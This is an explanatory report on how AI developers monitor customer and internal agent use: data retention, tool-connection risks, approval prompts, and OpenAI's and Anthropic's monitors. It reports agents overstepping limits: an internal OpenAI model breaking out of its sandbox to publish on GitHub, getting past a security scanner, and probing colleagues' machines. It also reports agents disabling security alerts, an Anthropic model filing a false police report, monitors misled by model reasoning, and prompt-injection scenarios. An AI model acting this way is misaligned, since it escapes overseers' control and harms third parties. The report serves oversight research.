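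### What zero data retention removes

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer when necessary to comply with the law or protect others. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. If OpenAI approves a customer for zero data retention, it leaves the prompts and responses out of these logs and ignores any request to store a response. The customer becomes responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's policies. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images that its scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has a person review them, because US law requires it to report such material.

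Checks on live traffic still run for these customers, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks assess each interaction separately. A rough calculation shows how much a monitor could gain by combining several interactions. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a certain kind of request is five times as likely to come from a malicious account as from a legitimate one. After one such request, the chance that the account is malicious is still only about 1 in 2,000, which is far too low to justify blocking it. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests never gets beyond that figure. If a monitor combines six such requests and each counts as separate evidence, the chance rises to about 61%. The true figure would be lower, because the requests usually won't be fully separate evidence. A legitimate security researcher,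 for example, also sends many similar requests.

A provider could keep a tally of the classifiers' results without keeping any text, and OpenAI's rules appear to allow this. The tally would cover only what the classifiers were set to detect at the time. If investigators later learned of a new kind of attack, they couldn't search earlier traffic for it. They also couldn't read the six requests to check whether a researcher sent them.

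Zero retention also has drawbacks for customers. OpenAI warns that alerts on zero-retention requests may not include a reason, and a halted conversation can't resume. The customer then has to work out from its own records what the agent did wrong.

### The case for deleting the text

Many customers have good reasons to accept these losses. Hospitals, banks and law firms hold other people's information and often have legal duties about who may see it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a regulated company may have to notify its customers and rewrite its contracts if it lets an AI provider store such data.

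A promise not to misuse stored data also gives less protection than not storing it, because thieves can steal stored data and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that, in the New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data.

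Anthropic nevertheless withdrew zero retention for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 and began keeping their traffic for 30 days. It argued that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts. It had also seen people use stolen company credentials, which is hard to spot because each request looks normal by itself. These are fairly strong reasons for keeping some history, but weaker reasons for keeping 30 days of it. As Help Net Security points out, Anthropic did not claim that detection requires exactly that period.

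Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic didn't impose the requirement on its latest Opus model.

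### Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to avoid the choice between deleting data and detecting risks. The customer's text stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can take action against the customer on that basis. To appeal, the customer can investigate its own records and choose to share them. OpenAI also said it was developing a version in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer holds.

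OpenAI claims that this will let it detect people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or present a threat as routine research. It also hopes to catch agents that drift from their instructions over a long task, for instance by continuing to act after the user has told them to stop. The preview gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell from it how much of the lost ability the system restores.

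OpenAI's staff still wouldn't be able to read the text, which matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. They would have to decide from a label whether a company doing suspicious security work is an attacker or a firm testing its own network. The arrangement should work well for stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to find the thief. It is much less reassuring if the misuse comes from the customer itself, or from the employee who reads the alerts. Activity spread over several companies could be harder still to detect, since each company's text would be stored separately.

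The privacy promise is also limited because software that OpenAI wrote must read the text to scan it, even if no employee can. Customers have to trust that the software sends back only the label. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes technical guarantees to supplement the company's word. Confidential computing runs a program in memory that the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running. Tetali acknowledges unsolved difficulties with appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates seem particularly difficult because a provider needs to change its monitor quickly when attackers change their methods, and customers have to verify the program again after every change.

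OpenAI has since added the system to its documentation, along with two conditions that qualify the August promise. After written notice, it may make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. It may then keep those customers' text in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it may instead keep the requests that its classifiers flag and have staff read them, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Safety Retention partly fixes the weakness with ambiguous cases, but it starts only after notice to the customer, so it can't recover what OpenAI has already deleted.

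| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who can examine it later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | OpenAI, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI's systems and, in some cases, its staff |
| Zero data retention | Not kept, apart from flagged images | Only the customer, from its own records |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's systems and the customer |
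| Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | OpenAI's systems; staff only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged requests | OpenAI's systems and staff |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud storage, 30 days | Anthropic's software and the customer |

Anthropic's system, the last in the table, resembles OpenAI's but keeps the 30-day requirement. Anthropic announced it in September and planned to release an early version on November 23, 2026. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the software occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data. The customer receives an alert with details of the transcript, while Anthropic receives an alert without access to the data. The monitoring happens after the fact, and the customer needs staff who can act on the alerts. Anthropic has not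 disclosed how much past traffic the software considers at once, which determines how slowly a pattern can develop and still be caught.

Metz also reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would remove the brief access to prompts and answers that the company still has under zero data retention. OpenAI could not read the text even while its model processed it, so any monitor would have to run inside the same sealed environment as the model.

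### Models sold through a cloud provider

Businesses often buy access to a model from a cloud company instead of from its developer. The cloud company then holds the customer's account, and what the developer can see depends on its arrangements with the cloud company.

Anthropic's June rule gave it an unusually clear view of how customers used Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company kept conversations with both models for 30 days on every platform, so customers couldn't avoid the rule by going through a cloud provider. Reviewers approved by Anthropic could read flagged conversations through a logged process, and the company could keep those conversations for up to two years.

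Under the new system, Anthropic sees much less. The cloud service runs Anthropic's scanning software on data in the customer's own storage, and Anthropic gets the alert but can't open the conversation behind it. Pragya, in *Anthropic data retention policy changed*, reports that this will work for direct customers and those who come through a cloud provider, while the June rule still applies to non-enterprise customers. Anthropic depends on the cloud company to run the software properly and on the customer to investigate. That may be acceptable for a large bank with a security team, but a small company with the same access might not read the alert.

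These arrangements cover only Anthropic's most capable models. The 30-day rule never covered Opus, so they don't show what Anthropic can see when a cloud customer uses it. OpenAI's table of monitored requests likewise has no entry for models that Microsoft or Amazon hosts. A business that moves an agent from OpenAI's API to one of those services should ask OpenAI and the new host whether the misalignment monitor still runs and, if so, who receives its alerts.

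## New agent tools: actions that a text monitor does not see

A model's provider often can't see inside the external systems that an agent's tools act on. When an agent sends an email, for example, a monitor can read the agent's instruction and the confirmation that comes back, but the message itself goes out through someone else's server. Customers can add such a tool in minutes without changing the model, so nothing prompts the provider to test the model again.

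### A tool call, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to archive the finished tasks in her company's website project. The assistant can do this because the app she uses is connected to the project software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for such connections, sets out roughly the following sequence.

The app first requests a list of tools from the project software's server. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts, and the app adds these to the model's prompt. The model then writes a call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, here the website project and the status "finished". The call has no effect until the app sends it to the server, with a credential that the employee granted when she connected the app to the project software. The server then runs its own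 code to archive the tasks and returns a result such as "42 tasks archived". The app adds this text to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

| Step | What a monitor of the conversation receives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The description enters the prompt | The tool's name, description and inputs | Whether the description matches the code |
| The model writes a call | The tool's name and the chosen inputs | Whether anyone still needs those tasks |
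| Outside software runs the call | Nothing | The credential, its powers and the records that change |
| The result returns as text | The server's account of what happened | Any effect that the account leaves out |
| The operator later updates the tool | A new description, if there is one | New code behind an old description |

A blocking monitor has to act between the call and its execution.

The credential is easy to overlook because a call looks the same whether the employee connected with an administrator's account or one that can open only a single project. A mistake made with the administrator's account could do far more damage. Later changes are also hard to spot. Under the protocol, a server can change its list of tools and should notify apps that subscribe to such notices. But the notice covers only changes to the list, so if the operator updates the code behind an unchanged entry,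 nothing new appears in the conversation.

### Tools the developer never reviewed

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* (2025) explains that MCP servers provide tools, and an AI app connects to the servers through an MCP client. GitHub's server, for example, lets a model read and change what is on GitHub. The UK AI Security Institute compares the standard to a universal plug, because any compatible agent can use any server, whether it offers a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet.

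Chatbots also offer connectors, links to popular apps that a user can switch on. The chatbot's provider has at least had the chance to check these, but customers can use unofficial tools before a connector is available. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on December 5, 2024. Anthropic added a calendar connector the following April, and OpenAI did so in August.

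Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description fully cover its effects. The Model Context Protocol has labels for tools that only read data or that can destroy it, but these labels are described as hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026), because a server's operator could label a tool read-only and still have it delete files. Apps should therefore distrust labels from unknown servers and assume the worst about a tool with no labels. Many servers provide no labels, and apps differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Most apps trust a tool once the user has installed it, which leaves the user to review it.

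### From reading a calendar to sending email

Suppose a company's staff use an assistant that can only read their calendars. The company has tested whether the assistant answers questions about free time correctly, and what happens when a stranger's invitation contains misleading instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The worst result was a wrong answer, which the user could check against the calendar.

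An administrator then connects an email tool so that the assistant can propose meeting times to people outside the company. The model and the calendar tool have not changed, but a misleading invitation could now cause the assistant to send someone's private schedule to a stranger. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The calendar assistant already had the first two. A reviewer who examined each tool separately might reasonably approve both, because the danger comes from having them in the same session.

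| Set up for the calendar assistant | Why it is out of date |
|---|---|
| Test: are its answers about free time correct? | It doesn't measure whether the assistant picks the right recipient or sends a message nobody requested |
| Test: can a misleading invitation cause a wrong answer? | The possible harm now includes a message to an outsider |
| Permission: read any appointment without asking | Users agreed to this when only they would see the answer |
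| Permission: the user's original consent | It covered reading a calendar, not writing in the user's name |
| Monitor instruction: flag harmful text in answers | A politely worded email can still go to the wrong person |
| Monitor instruction: treat reading private appointments as normal | Reading followed by sending needs a check as a sequence |

The company would have to repeat the invitation test with the email tool connected and give the monitor the expected recipients. It could avoid much of this work with a narrower tool. A misleading invitation would do much less harm if the assistant could only draft messages for the user to send, or could email only people already invited to the meeting.

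### How quickly action tools have spread

Srikumar and Nguyen rely on a study by Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, for their claim that most tools used by agents now take actions. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, mainly on GitHub. A Claude model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyze it, and action tools, which change something outside the conversation. Fourteen people each checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 81% of them.

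To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads from two large software registries. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65%. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These are harder to monitor than a tool with an obvious risk, such as one for transferring cryptocurrency, because a browser tool can do almost anything a website allows.

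These percentages are based on downloads, so they don't measure the share of agents' actions that change something. An installed tool may never run. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with 15 action tools and five reading tools adds three times as much to the action total as to the reading total, even if its users only read. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the servers. They leave out ready-made chatbot connectors and many servers that run remotely, so they mostly show what software developers were trying out.

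The starting figure is less reliable than the final one because it comes from the month Anthropic released the protocol, when few people used it. Downloads were still about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026. Stein also recorded the tools on older servers only once, in October 2025, and applied that list to earlier months. If those servers had added action tools by then, the true starting share was lower and the rise steeper. The shift toward action is probably real, but its size among ordinary users is unknown.

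### The Asana exposure

Asana, which makes project-planning software for companies, introduced an optional MCP server in early May 2025. On June 4 it discovered a bug that could have let users in one organization see another's data through the server. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk, and reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. According to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), Asana disabled the server from June 5 to 17 while it fixed the bug. It also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually.

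TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes that the platform was leaking data for a month. In its own notice, quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said only that the bug "could have potentially exposed" information. No outside attacker caused the problem.

An AI provider's monitor would have had little chance of catching it. Suppose a user asks for overdue tasks and the result includes some from another company. The user has authorized the tool, the call is proper, and the result is ordinary project text that doesn't identify who may read it. Only Asana had the permission records needed to check whether the user was allowed to see those tasks.

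### Reviews, read-only access and logs

A provider or a customer's security team can review a tool before making it available, and this can catch a misleading description or a request for excessive permissions. A reviewer would probably have found Asana's bug only by connecting from two organizations and looking for one's data in the other's results, which takes much more work than reading the documentation.

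Automated review of descriptions is also fairly weak. Yan built a classifier that used a tool's name, description and inputs to predict what it could do, then simulated a rule banning each category of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a banned category. When Yan had it refer uncertain cases to the user, 11% could still have run without review. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. But even a correct review applies only to the version the reviewer examined, and the operator of a remote server can change the tool the next day.

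Read-only mode prevents a tool from changing anything, but its reliability depends on what enforces it. If the app only hides tools that lack a read-only label, a tool wrongly labeled read-only can still make changes. If the credential permits only reading, the outside service will refuse any change the model requests. Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode. Many of the others presumably want an agent that can edit their files. The mode also wouldn't have protected Asana's customers, because the exposure came from reading.

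Logs on the tool's side record what the AI provider can't observe, such as which account acted and which records changed. Security Boulevard advised Asana's customers to check their logs. An investigator usually also needs the provider's log, because the tool's log won't show what the user asked for. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format that records which model and tools an agent used and what data it accessed. This would make the two logs easier to combine, but it would help only after the event. Asana lets its larger enterprise customers block individual AI apps from its server, so they can act on what they find without disconnecting everyone.

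### Approving each action

The protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Approval prompts allow this by showing the user a proposed action and blocking it until the user answers. In principle, the user knows better than any monitor what the task requires.

Users approve almost every command that an agent asks to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, its programming agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do read some things before agreeing.

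Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad command by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits the usual explanation that people tire of prompts, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% approved the command even early on, so showing fewer prompts would leave most of the problem in place. Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to replace the prompts, and the testers weren't protecting their own code, so developers working on real projects may do better, but they would have to do several times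 better for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

Yan's results are less bleak. In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 people whose approval was required for every action let through 96 of 238 excessive actions, or 40%. Nearly a third of those approvals were for a phone call to confirm a flight, which many travelers might welcome. Without that call, the figure falls to 32%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. This may partly explain why these people caught more than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks and participants were too different to be sure.

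In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the user. Users still approved 46% of the excessive actions, so the protection failed at the user's decision.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, even though they received fewer prompts than the people who approved each action individually. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these participants saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them. Yan is also the sole author of the preprint, and participants had nothing real at stake. But all three groups reported a high sense of control, so users' confidence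 in a permission system is poor evidence that it works.

Many people skip some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An app that offers to stop asking after several approvals could therefore get permanent permission for actions the user approved only out of fatigue.

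### A monitor that checks each call

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier checks each potentially risky action before it runs and can block it. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

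The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it shouldn't, or the results that tools return, which might contain planted instructions. A separate check reads the results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to judge. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

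The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Auto mode also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Of the 116 that it allowed, the testers had caught six. Having the testers check every command the classifier approved would have raised its detection rate by about half a percentage point, but it would also have brought back all the prompts.

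Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is harder to interpret because users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which no attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection in that test.

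Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its testers caught so little. The advice makes more sense for a rare request that a responsible engineer has time to examine than for one of dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Yan's results suggest that making requests rare isn't enough, and some actions are better blocked outright. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve a category of such actions, which includes sending a company's secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

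Anthropic has also given the classifier some information from outside the conversation. Before an agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private, because the same command can be routine when the destination is private and a leak when it is public. A new tool may need its own check. For the calendar assistant, the monitor would have to look up whether an email's recipient works at the company or is already on the meeting's guest list.

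## Agents used by the developer's own staff

The companies that develop the most capable models also give agents to their own engineers and researchers. These agents act through tools, so monitoring them involves all the same difficulties as monitoring customers' agents. They may also run on models that no customer has, and some can edit the code of the systems that monitor them.

### How internal use differs from a product

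Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training job keeps crashing. The agent may need to read the company's code, search the chat channels where colleagues discussed the job and start test runs on a computing cluster. A customer's agent could need similar access to the customer's systems, but the developer's systems include the ones that train new models and run the monitors, so an agent's mistake there could carry over into a later model or hide other mistakes.

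Staff also get models before customers do, often while testing is still under way, and some models are never released. Anthropic has an internal model called Model 2 that it doesn't plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a developer does its main tests and disclosures as part of a public release, they may not cover a model like this.

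Misuse safeguards may also be weaker, either deliberately or through oversight. OpenAI says that an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards carried out most of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The chats in The Next Web's headline went without the filters for eleven months, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document that disclosed the gap, says that Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier.

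### The argument that nobody governed internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to this problem before the companies had published much about it. Most of the team worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it, and concluded that governance of the practice "appears absent" for the most advanced systems.

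Their argument starts from the fact that a new model exists inside the company before anyone else can use it. A company's most valuable use of a very capable model may be to automate the work of its own AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. This would help it build the next model sooner and extend its lead. It might then prefer to keep its best models to itself, and rules that apply only from public release would not cover the most important systems.

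Stix and her co-authors worried about two outcomes in particular. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could gain access and resources while helping to build its successors, or even while doing safety research. The company could also accumulate enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders realized what it had.

The evidence for "absent" was thin. The report acknowledges that the public knew very little about internal deployment and had no evidence on whether companies used these models with minimal scrutiny. The report could show that companies had not published rules, but a company might have had good controls and never described them.

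By October 30, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published accounts of their internal monitoring, which Diario TI (2026) compared. Outside reviewers had examined the systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's plan, published in June, treats agents as possible insider threats. A prototype monitor there reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact, and the company says most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager agents, not hostile intent. Diario TI found no published outside review of that system.

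Besides monitoring, Stix and colleagues had asked for tests for scheming before staff could use a model, access based on need, a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment, and emergency plans agreed with governments. The accounts that Diario TI compares deal mostly with how the companies monitor agents already in use. Outsiders can learn much less from them about who decides that a model is ready for staff, or what would make that person refuse.

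### OpenAI's monitor in March and October

In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. The monitor read everything an agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool calls. It did this after the agent had acted, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents bypassing restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

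Using such a capable monitor involves a trade-off. If a model were scheming, a copy of it might deliberately not report it. A weaker or older model is less likely to share its hidden aim but more likely to misunderstand what it reads. OpenAI's own tests support using a strong monitor. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. OpenAI published no detection rates, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

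OpenAI expanded the system after the Hugging Face incident and described the result on October 29. It now has four stages, with the cheapest first:

| Stage | What it examines | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activations | Flagged activity goes to the reviewer, with a random 5% of the rest |
| Model reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent |
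| Investigating agent | The agent's whole history; it can also run code in isolation | One version looks for incidents that need intervention, another for behavior worth studying |
| Automated cross-check, on sensitive workloads | The transcript alongside network logs and other system records | The system decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. It takes the random 5% because it doesn't yet know whether the probes can recognize unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes missed some behavior completely, a single occurrence would have a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. The chance that at least one occurrence had reached the reviewer would be about 51% after 14 occurrences and about 90% after 45. The sample is therefore reasonable for discovering a recurring problem, but it would probably miss a single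 serious act.

When OpenAI staff use Codex, the company's coding agent, the agent's activity skips the probes and goes straight to the model reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving toward a check at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how much an agent can do between reviews.

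Checking transcripts against network logs is probably the most important addition for sensitive work, because the logs don't depend on what the model writes. If an agent describes a routine test but the log records a connection to an unknown outside server, the investigator has evidence of a problem that the transcript alone wouldn't provide.

OpenAI's human response to alerts is weakest for agents used by its own staff. Top-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all activity. Only alerts from training runs on its most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Most other activity triggers pages only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex use. Staff may still review Codex cases later, but an agent could finish its work before they do.

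An automatic halt would make this delay less dangerous. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI would stop any flagged process if its teams couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Diario TI later reported that the company was still working on this at the end of October. OpenAI will have to reduce the false alarms before it introduces the halt, or the halt will stop a lot of legitimate work on nights and weekends.

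METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August. They examined the version from before the expansion and found several ways it could fail to run, including a fault that may have left about a tenth of eligible Codex traffic unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems. METR and Redwood did not assess the later changes, so OpenAI's account is the main evidence that the expanded system works better.

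### When the reasoning is a poor guide

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or OpenAI's reviewer may have recognized less of its bad behavior, since the reviewer relies heavily on the agent's chain of thought and Astra's reveals less than Sol's. The number of flags alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI's separate tests support the first, because Astra was also better at staying within its authorized scope.

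Reasoning can also mislead a monitor when it is fully visible. METR examined an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and around 50% when it could not. The model had apparently justified its actions well enough that the monitor did not flag them. This was one incident, so the figures may not apply elsewhere, but they fit Anthropic's experience with auto mode, where the classifier did worse when it saw the agent's explanations. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when they disagree. The extra cost would be easiest to justify for agents with access to critical systems.

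### Anthropic's monitoring and METR's review

Anthropic's internal monitoring has gradually spread from its coding agent to other uses. The company's February 2026 risk report lists automated monitoring of staff use of Claude Code and a separate check on pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). This check is useful because it applies to the finished change, whatever the agent wrote while making it. Another Anthropic report also lists sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach) and blocking classifiers for internal deployments.

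Anthropic's August risk report, which covers the period to July 15, describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact. The monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch. Anthropic says most high-risk internal use takes place on monitored surfaces but gives no percentages, and it reviews only a small sample of some traffic. In the report, it also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

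Later that month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the after-the-fact monitoring now covered most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Until those controls are in place, an employee could accidentally bypass a protection, and a monitor on the usual route might not detect it.

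METR has examined Anthropic's arrangements twice. In March, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of the monitoring. He found ways to make it much less likely to run, and a bug that left some agents' activity unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. Very basic attempts to mislead the monitors also succeeded.

In October, METR reviewed the August report and agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. It found areas with reduced coverage, simple ways to turn monitoring off, and human reviews that came days late. This is much less reassuring than the rating suggests, because the risk could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's monitoring did not get worse.

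In a case with a far longer delay, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. Anthropic disclosed the incident along with other unintended actions from its evaluations and internal use. Diario TI doesn't say whether a monitor had flagged the action earlier, so the delay could have come from slow detection or slow review.

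### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes early staff use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI gave only some staff access and monitored their use. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying.

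In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significantly better method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the submission. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm because the method was merely useful, but OpenAI could not have recalled confidential material either.

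On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked the attempt, but the model found a way past it and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI says this can happen because many safety controls check one action at a time, while a series of acceptable steps in a long task can lead to a result nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because its models had been remembering them less well as the work went on. It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the agent may continue. The company restored limited access several weeks before its July 20 report and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since.

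To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The test is sensible, but it is weak evidence about what the model might do next, because it covers failures that OpenAI already knew about and OpenAI gives no figures.

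Some of the low-severity ratings are also generous. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to access some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI bases its ratings on the damage done, an agent whose dangerous action fails by luck gets the same rating as one that attempted nothing dangerous.

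The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but objected that it restored access while the model was still severely misaligned. The monitor catches the model's attempts to get around restrictions but doesn't fix the misalignment that causes them, and a more capable model might make attempts that the monitor misses. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the real cause.

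OpenAI tried to change the model's behavior as well as monitor it, so the objection doesn't apply to everything it did. But the report measures the improvement mostly by what the safeguards caught. To answer thezvi, OpenAI would need to show how often the model attempted such actions before and after the new training. A sharp drop in attempts would make limited access under a monitor easier to defend.

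OpenAI also lets the user decide what happens after a pause. The user knows the task but may be impatient for it to finish. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, although they faced dozens of prompts in a session. A rare pause on an employee's own project should get more attention, especially if the alert explains which instruction the agent appears to have broken.

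### Agents that switched off the monitoring

In two cases from October 2026, agents interfered with monitoring during ordinary engineering work. In one, the agent took an instruction not to send Slack messages as a reason to disable security alerts. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates this to October 3 and identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Sol.

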